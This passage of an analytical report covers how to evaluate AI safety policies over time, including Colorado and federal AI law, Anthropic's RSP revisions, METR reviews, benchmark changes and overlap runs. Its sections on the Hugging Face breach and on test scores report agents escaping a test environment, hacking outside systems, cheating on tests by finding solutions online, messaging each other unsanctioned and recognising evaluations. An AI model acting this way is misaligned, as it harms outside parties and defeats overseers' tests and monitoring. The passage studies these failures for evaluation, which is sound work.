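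It is unclear whether the 2024 act ever took effect. Morrison Foerster told clients in *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026) that it would not. But the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets 1 January 2027 as the effective date for everything, including the repeal of the 2024 act, except a few provisions mostly on rulemaking and funding. On a literal reading, the 2024 act's duties therefore came into force on 30 June 2026 and will remain in force until the repeal. This makes little practical difference, because only the attorney general could enforce them and the court has barred him from even opening an investigation. However, a dataset that records only whether a law is in force could count these six months as regulated, although companies had no reason to fear enforcement.

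Secondary sources also introduce errors. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, but on 8 June Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) still gave the old deadline. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* wrongly dates the signing to 20 May.

The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement will probably start later. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) also covers any replacement passed in the same session. It protects violations from enforcement if they occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI must file within 28 days of the adoption of final rules. If the attorney general adopts the rules on 15 December 2026, xAI files on 12 January and the court takes 60 days to rule, violations up to 27 March would be protected. The new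 law also normally gives a company 60 days after a notice to fix a violation, so the first lawsuit would be unlikely before late May.

Companies have other reasons to wait. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. The attorney general had already said he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Lawmakers gave his department $46,190 and less than half a full-time post to carry out the law this fiscal year.

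An evaluator can still study how companies prepared for the 2024 act. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) lists annual impact assessments and formal risk-management frameworks among the duties that lawmakers dropped. A survey could ask which companies had started that work by April 2026 and whether they kept it up. The answers would give an estimate of how expecting the law affected companies. Crenshaw complains that the department has published no quantitative analysis of its rules, so there is no official cost estimate for comparison. No one can estimate how the 2024 duties would have affected discrimination once the state enforced them.

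Colorado also makes a poor comparison case for Europe. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the rewrite to worries about overregulation that it also sees in the EU's delay and in federal pressure on states. The new law's start date is another problem. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that California's rules on automated decisions take effect the same day, so companies that operate in both states will face two new sets of duties at once. Colorado's new record-keeping and reporting requirements may help later evaluators. Developers will have to keep changelogs and version identifiers for at least three years, and the attorney general must report enforcement figures every January from 2028.

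### US federal policy

Presidents have made much of US federal AI policy by executive order, which a successor can revoke with a signature. President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make developers of very large models report on their training, security and safety tests. The department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalised it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it.

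Three days after revoking the order, Trump told officials to review what agencies had done under it and reverse anything that conflicted with his own policy. The Biden administration's rules for agencies' own use of AI stayed in place until April 2025, when the White House replaced them. An evaluator can check which of the order's deadlines agencies met and what they published, but can't assess the quarterly reports, because no company had to file one under the reporting rule.

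Trump issued an order against state AI laws in December 2025, but the federal government did not go to court under it for more than four months. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) identifies the Justice Department's intervention in the xAI case, in April 2026, as the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under that order.

In June 2026, another executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, an older power, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*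 (2026) describes these actions as licensing in practice. An evaluator who recorded only the order would classify federal policy that month as voluntary.

The withdrawal is easier to study than the framework because it has a clear start and end and certainly bound the company. An evaluator could look at where users went during those 19 days. The effect on safety would be much harder to isolate, partly because all 19 days fell within the 43 days of version 3.3 of Anthropic's RSP. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Until that changes, outsiders can't tell which models the framework covered or when.

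### Silent changes before and after SB 53

In Zhu's data, companies did not fully announce 60% of material changes (92 of 153) before SB 53 took effect and 67% (160 of 239) after. These rates come from only three revisions before that date and five after it, which are too few to show what the law did.

Most of the rise comes from the different mix of companies in the two periods. Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, and their combined share rises only from 61% (68 of 111 changes) before the law to 63% (71 of 113) after it. If each company counts equally, instead of each change, the average falls from 65% to 58%, so even the direction of the result depends on the weighting.

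Chance could easily produce a gap of this size. Averaged by revision, the rate rises from 63% to 68%. Of the 56 ways to choose which three of the eight revisions came first, 16 give a rise at least that large.

The comparison also can't show whether companies revised their policies in anticipation of the law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, so companies had three months' notice before it took effect. The only traced revision from those months is xAI's, and xAI published no account of it. Google DeepMind's revision of 22 September counts as "before", although the legislature had already passed the bill.

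The silent rate also doesn't directly measure compliance with the law. The justification that SB 53 requires need not list every changed commitment, so full compliance could leave the rate unchanged. More than a third of the later changes (86 of 239) come from Anthropic's rewrite of the RSP, which is not the document the company uses to meet the law.

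## Checking whether a rule was followed and why it was changed

Once an evaluator knows which policy applied on a given date, they need to find out whether the company followed it. Adherence is how closely the company followed its policy during the period studied. A study that leaves out adherence measures the effect of publishing the policy, which may differ a lot from the effect of following it.

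Suppose a company promises to filter all its traffic. The filter stops 90% of the harmful requests it screens, but the company runs it on only 60% of the traffic. If harmful requests are spread evenly across the traffic, the policy stops 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of them. An evaluator who assumed full coverage would conclude that the filter catches only about half of the harmful requests it screens and might recommend a better filter, when the company mostly needs to run the existing one on the rest of its traffic. The policy would stop less than 54% if attackers learned which traffic was unfiltered and sent more of their requests there.

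Both numbers are useful. Medical researchers often report a drug's effect on everyone assigned to take it separately from its effect on those who actually took it. Here, 54% measures the effect of adopting the policy, and 90% measures the effect of the safeguard when it is actually used.

Evaluators can't score some commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that vague wording often makes it difficult to determine whether a company kept its commitments. They also note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promises only that it "may consider" pausing, nothing it does could break that promise, so evaluators should code it as untestable and not count it as kept.

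### What counts as evidence

| Evidence | Main weakness | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Company self-review | The company decides what to check and what to report | Strong for lapses it admits, weak for claims of compliance |
| Risk report | As above, and the public edition may omit evidence | Moderate, but strong where it discloses a failure |
| Outside review | Depends on access, and the company may be able to redact it | Moderate to strong |
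| Incident report | Covers only failures that someone noticed | Strong on the case itself, weak on how common such cases are |

A company's admission of failure is more credible than its claim of success because the admission goes against its interests. Outsiders know about the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters because Anthropic disclosed it in its August Risk Report. Zvi lists other process failures from that report, including an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. However, a report may lack such admissions only because nobody looked for failures.

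The incidents a company finds can depend on how thoroughly it searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which the company's models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. The scan found three. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, the company discovered a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The fourth incident dates from January 2026, when version 2.2 of the RSP was still in force, while the earliest of the first three happened in April. An evaluator's record should therefore include the date and scope of the search behind each entry.

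Staff reports are similarly hard to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded its internal channels for reporting breaches of the RSP and added a way to make informal inquiries. If reports rose afterwards, it could just be because reporting had become easier. Stelling and colleagues gave a score of zero for internal audit to seven of the twelve frameworks they assessed, so many companies may also lack an independent internal check.

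### Anthropic's review of its first year

Anthropic's self-review, published with version 2.0 of its RSP in October 2024, is a useful example because it lists specific shortfalls and what the company did about each.

| Subject of the rule | Shortfall | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|
| Testing every three months | The latest round finished three days late | Extended the interval to six months and clarified its definition |
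| Placeholder tasks for testing autonomy | Staff replaced the tasks without updating the policy | Clarified the policy |
| Drawing out a model's full ability | Some tests lacked basic techniques | Began tracking such gaps systematically |
| A sixfold safety buffer | Tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish it | Noted the problem in the new policy |

The autonomy tests were meant to show whether a model could do tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic thought its replacement tests measured this better than the placeholders, and the old policy was ambiguous about whether replacing them required a revision. The missing techniques included best-of-N, letting the model try several times and keeping the best attempt. Without it, a test can make a model look less capable than it is. The buffer meant that tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still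 a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a dangerous level. Effective compute is a measure of training scale that also counts better methods. Anthropic had no technique that could predict this margin with confidence.

Anthropic judged that every shortfall posed minimal risk. This is easy to accept for the three days, especially as the company used them to improve the tests. The missing techniques worry me more because their absence could have hidden a dangerous ability, though Anthropic thought the risk of this was low. Anthropic also reported "a small number of instances" without stating how many requirements it had checked, so nobody can calculate an adherence rate from the review.

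Anthropic responded to three of the four cases by changing the policy's text, so the problem with counting missed deadlines applies to those three. The same conduct counts as four shortfalls under version 1.0 but probably only one, the missing techniques, under version 2.0.

An evaluator can avoid mistaking a revised rule for better conduct by making two entries. The first records whether the company followed the rule in force at the time, such as "version 1.0, three-month interval, missed by three days, source: company", and stays the same even if the rule later changes. The second records the revision, such as "15 October 2024, interval doubled, prompted by the missed deadline". It also helps to record the actual number of days between rounds of testing, which can be compared across both versions.

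Anthropic concluded from the review that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better. More flexible rules may well be safer, but they are harder to check. For example, version 2.2 of the RSP required Anthropic to make a detailed case about misalignment once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and more subjective than it would like. The company published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. An evaluator who checked only the RSP would miss this extra step.

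### What outside reviewers can add

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff to judge the models' research ability. METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

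METR's October review covered a different section of the August report, on misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

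This makes it hard to credit the policy with the low risk. Suppose a model is so limited that, without safeguards, it would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. Excellent safeguards that remove 90% of the risk would lower it to 1 in 100,000, and poor ones that remove 10% would lower it to 9 in 100,000. A reviewer might reasonably call all three figures low, so the company would have received the same rating without the policy, and the rating is very weak evidence about the safeguards. If the next model's risk without safeguards is 1 in 100, the quality of its safeguards will matter much more, and the earlier rating will be little help in predicting how good they are.

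A year earlier, METR had relied partly on limited capability in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic also begins its argument in the August report by claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and discusses mitigation only in its fifth claim.

Giving reviewers more access doesn't always give readers more evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review but redacted nothing. METR saw extensive private data for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted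 material.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. When a company's promise takes effect at a threshold, an evaluator has to determine whether a model has crossed it before judging whether the company kept the promise.

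The dates of a review also matter, because a policy can change while the review is under way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. For Anthropic, the first eight days fell under version 2.2 of the RSP and the other 21 under version 3.0. AI companies have begun to embed evaluators in their offices, and these evaluators may eventually supply more continuous data.

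### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a difficult set of hacking tasks, when AI agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding its solutions online.

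OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. Constantin quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, which could mean that the old framework had failed, that the company had failed to apply it, or that it had not covered the case.

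The published text best supports the last of these. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before deployment. Only a model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. OpenAI had rated Sol as High and never intended to release the research model. If that model was also High, the framework did not require OpenAI to monitor it during an internal test.

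If the model was Critical, however, OpenAI failed to apply its policy. Under the definition in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can qualify as Critical by devising and carrying out novel cyberattacks on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The agents broke into real systems through previously unknown flaws, and no human directed them to do so. But they also used login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, and people could disagree about whether their targets were hardened. OpenAI's summary of the incident gives no rating for the research model.

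OpenAI lapsed more clearly in how it handled warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some early signals. This is evidence about its incident response, which it handles under a separate plan.

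The framework failed in that its scope was too narrow, so a company could follow it and still have this breach. The breach is little evidence about whether monitoring works, because the monitors were not running. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, although OpenAI had by then used hindsight to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody had acted effectively on the signs in May.

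Before drawing a conclusion, an evaluator would also need to check the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May to explain how its practices align with California and EU requirements. The framework was in force during the breach, and California's SB 53 requires companies to describe how they manage risks from internal use. The evaluator would also need to check whether the responsible staff changed while the text stayed the same. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

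OpenAI gave both the breach and Astra, a model that had played no part in it, as reasons for the rewrite. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company said its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and that it was monitoring all of Astra's agentic uses. Much of its response to Astra applied the old framework, which already required safeguards during the development of Critical models.

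By 18 August, OpenAI had introduced a wider monitoring requirement, which covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at Sol's level or above used tools. It estimated that the monitoring took computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. By 18 November, the company was monitoring all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. An evaluator should date each measure from when it began, because a before-and-after study based on the date of the rewritten framework would include months of the new monitoring in the "before" period.

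### Connecticut's speeding crackdown

Both the breach and the new rules are examples of revision in response to events, where the outcome a policy is meant to affect prompts a change in the policy. Donald Campbell and H. Laurence Ross described the statistical problem this creates in their 1968 paper *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*.

Connecticut had 324 traffic deaths in 1955. That December, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that the state would suspend the licences of drivers convicted of speeding. Deaths fell to 284 in 1956, and Ribicoff credited the programme with saving 40 lives, a 12.3% reduction.

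Campbell and Ross looked at deaths over several years and in neighbouring states. The 1955 toll was unusually high, which was probably partly why the state acted. When an outcome varies from year to year, a more ordinary year usually follows an extreme one, even if nobody intervenes. This is called regression to the mean. Deaths continued to fall after 1956, so the crackdown may have helped, but Campbell and Ross found no unequivocal proof that it had.

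The fall of 40 deaths is weak evidence that the state's action worked. If each death were an independent event, chance alone would typically produce a difference of roughly √(324 + 284) ≈ 25 between two such years. A fall of 40 is about 1.6 times that, which is not very unusual. The state also acted after a bad year, when deaths were likely to fall anyway.

Campbell and Ross also checked whether the policy was followed. The state suspended many more licences for speeding, but courts acquitted a larger share of people charged with speeding, and more drivers were caught driving while suspended. The penalty was therefore weaker in practice than the one Ribicoff had announced.

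### Rules tightened after an incident

For an outcome with a stable average, the expected size of the rebound is

expected next value = average + r × (latest value − average)

where r is the correlation between one period and the next. In an invented example, a company has 4, 6, 5 and then 14 incidents in successive months. It tightens its rules and has 7, 6 and 5 incidents in the next three. If the usual average is 5 and r is 0.2, we would expect 5 + 0.2 × (14 − 5) = 6.8 incidents in the month after the peak without any new rule. The actual number was 7, so the halving from 14 is no evidence that the rule worked.

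Comparing longer periods helps, but the evaluator has to decide whether to include the month that prompted the change. With that month included, the average falls from 7.25 incidents before the rule to 6 after, which looks like an improvement. Without it, the average rises from 5 to 6. Including the month gives it too much weight, but excluding it makes no allowance for bad months, so it is best to report both comparisons.

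OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their rules in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks after its own incidents and extended its monitoring to most other internal use of AI agents. A charitable reading is that both companies learned from real failures and fixed their causes. A critic would say that they adopted safeguards they should already have had, and can now claim credit for any drop in incidents that follows. Incidents might drop partly because the companies had paused some of the riskiest work.

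Regression to the mean can't explain every improvement, because it applies only when the bad period was partly bad luck. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. If the underlying problem was growing, incidents might have risen further without the new rules, and a simple before-and-after comparison would understate how much the rules helped.

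### Rules loosened before a release

Version 2.2 of the RSP took effect on 14 May 2025. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied its ASL-3 protections. The revision, which Anthropic called minor, amended a footnote about which attackers the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The old text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders as separate groups, so the company no longer had to protect its models against a sophisticated employee acting without a state's help.

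On the innocent reading, Anthropic was about to apply the standard for the first time and found that it had written a stricter one than it intended. Stopping skilled insiders is very difficult, and correcting the text before the release is more honest than falsely claiming to meet the standard. Anthropic also disclosed the change and published a redline. On the critical reading, Anthropic could not meet its own standard in time, so it lowered the standard instead of delaying the model. Insiders are also a serious threat, because they may already have some access to systems that an outside thief would have to break into.

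The timing fits both readings, since companies are most likely to notice a badly drafted rule when it is about to constrain them, which is also when they have the strongest reason to weaken it. The same disagreement came up over version 3.0. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic for abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and chief executive Dario Amodei, in the same exchange, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

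Internal records from before May 2025 might show whether staff had already raised the footnote as a drafting problem. An evaluator could also score Anthropic's security on 22 May against both versions. If the security met both, the revision did not affect whether Anthropic could release Opus 4 under its own rules. If it met only version 2.2, Anthropic needed the revision to comply, whatever the motive for the change.

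Neither result would show how the revision affected risk. Rules loosened just before a release apply to a more capable model than the old rules did, so risk may rise for reasons unrelated to the wording. A before-and-after comparison would tend to include some of the danger from the new model in the estimated effect of the looser rule, just as the Connecticut comparison included some of the ordinary fall after a bad year in the estimated effect of the crackdown.

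## Keeping test results and incident counts comparable

Evaluators of AI safety policies mostly have to rely on test scores and incident counts, and testers revise their tests about as often as companies revise their policies. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a measure's reliability (its consistency) from its validity (how accurately it reflects what it is meant to measure). Evaluators want both, but the two often conflict. If testers leave a test unchanged for two years, its scores stay consistent, but the test may no longer cover what current models can do.

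### How a score can move when safety has not

The time horizon, which METR publishes for many models, is one of the most widely used measures of AI ability. It is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as a common scale because individual benchmarks lack one and saturate quickly. But measured time horizons have changed for reasons unrelated to the models.

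Changing the tasks in a test can change a model's measured time horizon. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and edited 53, often because the old wording was confusing or let models cheat. The measured time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 for GPT-5 and fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 for a 2023 version of GPT-4.

A grading rule can matter even more. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often exploited bugs in the tests. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The calculation can also change after grading. In March, METR (2026)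 corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones, so it also changed the trend.

Better elicitation, meaning better ways of drawing out a model's full ability, also raises scores. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, showed this in mid-2026 in *More compute, more capability*. It raised the amount of text a model could process per hacking task from 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) to 50 million. The best models' time horizon, this time for an 80% success rate, rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year also became about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of a large token budget.

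Tests can also saturate, as Anthropic's tests of automated AI research have. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was solving the six longest tasks in AISI's set of short hacking tests on every attempt. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater of the security company Armadin says public hacking benchmarks were already "totally saturated" by the last quarter of 2025.

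Finally, models may recognise that they are in a test. In April 2026, AISI reported putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed test environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. Neither case shows that recognition changed a safety score, but it could. Suppose a model gives in to 2% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 10% when it does not. If it recognises 20% of tests, its measured failure rate is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4%. A later model with the same two rates that recognises 70% of tests would score 4.4%, almost half as much, although its failure rate outside tests would still be 10%.

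### The UK's successive cyber ranges

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. It has used three since the start of 2026, and their results show how hard it is to compare scores when testers must keep building harder tests.

| Results published | Range | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 |
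| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview, 6 of 10; GPT-5.5, 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol, none; GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 completed; GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to the abstract of *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* warned that test ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could no longer separate the best models. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which has stronger security and, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), no deliberately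 planted way in.

The April and May results for The Last Ones, 3 of 10 and 6 of 10, are both labeled Mythos Preview, but they come from different checkpoints, or saved stages of the model. An evaluator who recorded only the name might think both results came from the same system. The difference could also be due to chance, since ten attempts is a small sample.

The December results cannot be compared directly with those from either earlier range. A 100% success rate on Zero Energy is clearly more impressive than 30% on The Last Ones, but the size of the difference is unknown. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models solved the range in every completed run and Sol in none. To link Zero Energy to an earlier range, AISI would need a model that solves each in some runs but not all. None of these three models did so on Zero Energy.

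When success rates reach their maximum, other measurements, such as time and cost, can still distinguish the models. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI intended. If AISI corrects the error, the range will be a new version of the test, even if it keeps the same name.

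### Overlap runs

In an overlap run, the tester scores an unchanged system on both the old and the new test, with the same settings. The comparability ratio is the new result divided by the old one.

Suppose a company's safeguard fails on 12% of the attacks in an old test and 20% of those in a new, harder test. The comparability ratio is 20 / 12 = 1.67. The company then introduces a new safeguard, which fails on 15% of the attacks in the new test.

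| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old safeguard | 12% | 20% |
| New safeguard | Not run | 15% |

The overlap run shows that failures on the same test fell from 20% to 15%, a reduction of a quarter. Someone who saw only the published figures, which rose from 12% to 15%, would conclude that things got worse. To continue the old series, the company can divide the new safeguard's 15% by the ratio of 1.67, which gives 9%, also a quarter below 12%.

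We can compare 20% with 15% without the ratio because both results come from the new test. Only the 9% figure requires the ratio, and it assumes that the new test is harder for both safeguards in the same proportion.

This assumption can easily be wrong. Suppose all the attacks in the old test were in English, while half of those in the new one are in other languages. The old safeguard fails on 12% of the English attacks and 28% of the others, which averages 20%. The new safeguard also fails on 12% of the English attacks but on only 18% of the others, which averages 15%. On the old test, the new safeguard would therefore fail on 12% of attacks, not the 9% estimated from the ratio. The new safeguard's own ratio is 15 / 12 = 1.25. The company improved its protection only against attacks in other languages, which the old test left out.

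A ratio also becomes unreliable near the ends of the scale. With a ratio of 1.67, a safeguard that failed on 70% of the old test would fail on 117% of the new one, which is impossible. Working with odds avoids this problem. The odds of failure are 12/88 on the old test and 20/80 on the new one, so they rise by a factor of 1.83. With that factor, the weak safeguard would fail on about 81% of the new test. The new safeguard would fail on 8.8% of the old test, close to the 9% from the simple ratio. This method still assumes that one factor suits every system.

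A small sample can also make the comparison inconclusive. If each safeguard were tested on its own sample of 200 attacks, the 95% interval for the five-point improvement would run from roughly −2 to 12 points, so the new safeguard might be no better. Testing both on the same attacks would usually narrow the interval.

### METR's overlap run

METR did an overlap run when it changed suites in January 2026. It measured 14 models again, including these six:

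| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 1.07 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 |

No single ratio fits all of these. Someone who used the November version of GPT-4 to link the suites would have predicted 58 minutes for GPT-5, but the actual result was 214. Some of the spread is noise, since the 95% interval for GPT-5 on the new suite runs from 117 to 480 minutes. But the older models mostly scored lower on the new suite and the newer ones mostly scored higher, so an evaluator should link the suites with a model close in ability to the one being judged.

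METR had also moved its tests to different software, so it ran a few models in all four combinations of old and new tasks and software. On the old tasks, o3 scored 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new. On the new tasks, the software made little difference, and o3 scored 116 minutes with the old and 119 with the new. METR attributes most of the overall change to the tasks and to chance. Without the extra runs, nobody could have separated the effect of the new software from the effect of the new tasks.

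The new suite also made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, time horizons doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. A post titled *METR Time Horizons* treated the faster estimate as the update's most relevant news for people who follow AI. The estimate is a legitimate finding about the new suite, which METR thinks is better overall, but it isn't evidence that progress sped up in January. Comparing the new 131 days with METR's original headline figure of seven months, or 196 days, is an even easier mistake to make. The original figure covered models back to 2019, so about half of the difference comes from starting in 2023 and the rest from the new suite.

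METR retested only 14 of the 33 models it had scored before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Two others were about to be withdrawn, so METR ran the new tasks on them with the old software. Testers who expect to change a test should run both versions on the old model before its developer retires it.

### Causes of death and school tests

Health statisticians have long dealt with the same problem. Countries record causes of death using the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and the United States switched from the ninth revision to the tenth starting with deaths in 1999. Statisticians coded a large set of 1996 death certificates under both revisions, which the CDC calls a bridge-coding study. It is an overlap run with the death certificates as the unchanged system.

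*Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) reported, for each major cause, the ratio of deaths recorded under the new rules to deaths recorded under the old ones. The ratio for influenza and pneumonia was about 0.70, so the new rules alone cut recorded deaths by about 30%. For Alzheimer's disease it was about 1.55, so recorded deaths would have risen by about 55% even if the same people had died of the same things.

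The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* gives a ratio of 1.19 for deaths from septicemia, or blood poisoning. It reports about 318 such deaths in the state in 1998 under the old rules and 376 in 1999 under the new ones, an apparent rise of 18%. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio gives 379, so there was no real change.

The department gives a range of 375.3 to 382.7 for the adjusted figure, but this covers only the uncertainty in the ratio. The count also varies by chance from year to year, as Connecticut's traffic deaths did, here by about √376 ≈ 19. AI testers also have to allow for both uncertainty in the link and variation between runs of the same test.

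The CDC recommends using the adjusted rates to measure change between 1998 and 1999, but warns that the national ratios may not suit groups defined by age, race or sex. The specific causes of death within each broad category vary between groups, so the new rules affect each group differently. The same problem arose with the safeguard that was weak against attacks in other languages.

School testing faces an extra difficulty, because pupils learn from taking a test and can't easily sit two versions. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American pupils, gets around this by giving the versions to separate random groups. It did so in 2004, when it revised a test whose results go back to the early 1970s. Rampey, Dion and Donahue (2009) report the average reading scores of nine-year-olds in *NAEP 2008 Trends in Academic Progress*:

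| | Old version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 212 | – |
| 2004 | 219 | 216 |
| 2008 | – | 220 |

Comparing the 2008 reading score with the old version's 2004 score suggests a gain of one point, while comparing it with the revised version's 2004 score gives a gain of four. Over the whole period, the raw scores rose by 8 points, from 212 to 220, but the gains measured within each version add up to 7 + 4 = 11. Part of the three-point gap between the versions in 2004 may reflect who took the test, because the revised version gave extra help to pupils with disabilities and those still learning English, which allowed more of them to take part.

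NAEP ran another bridge study when it moved from paper to tablets in 2017. Louisiana's schools chief, John White, questioned whether one national adjustment was fair to states whose students had little practice with computers. His objection was similar to the CDC's warning about subgroups.

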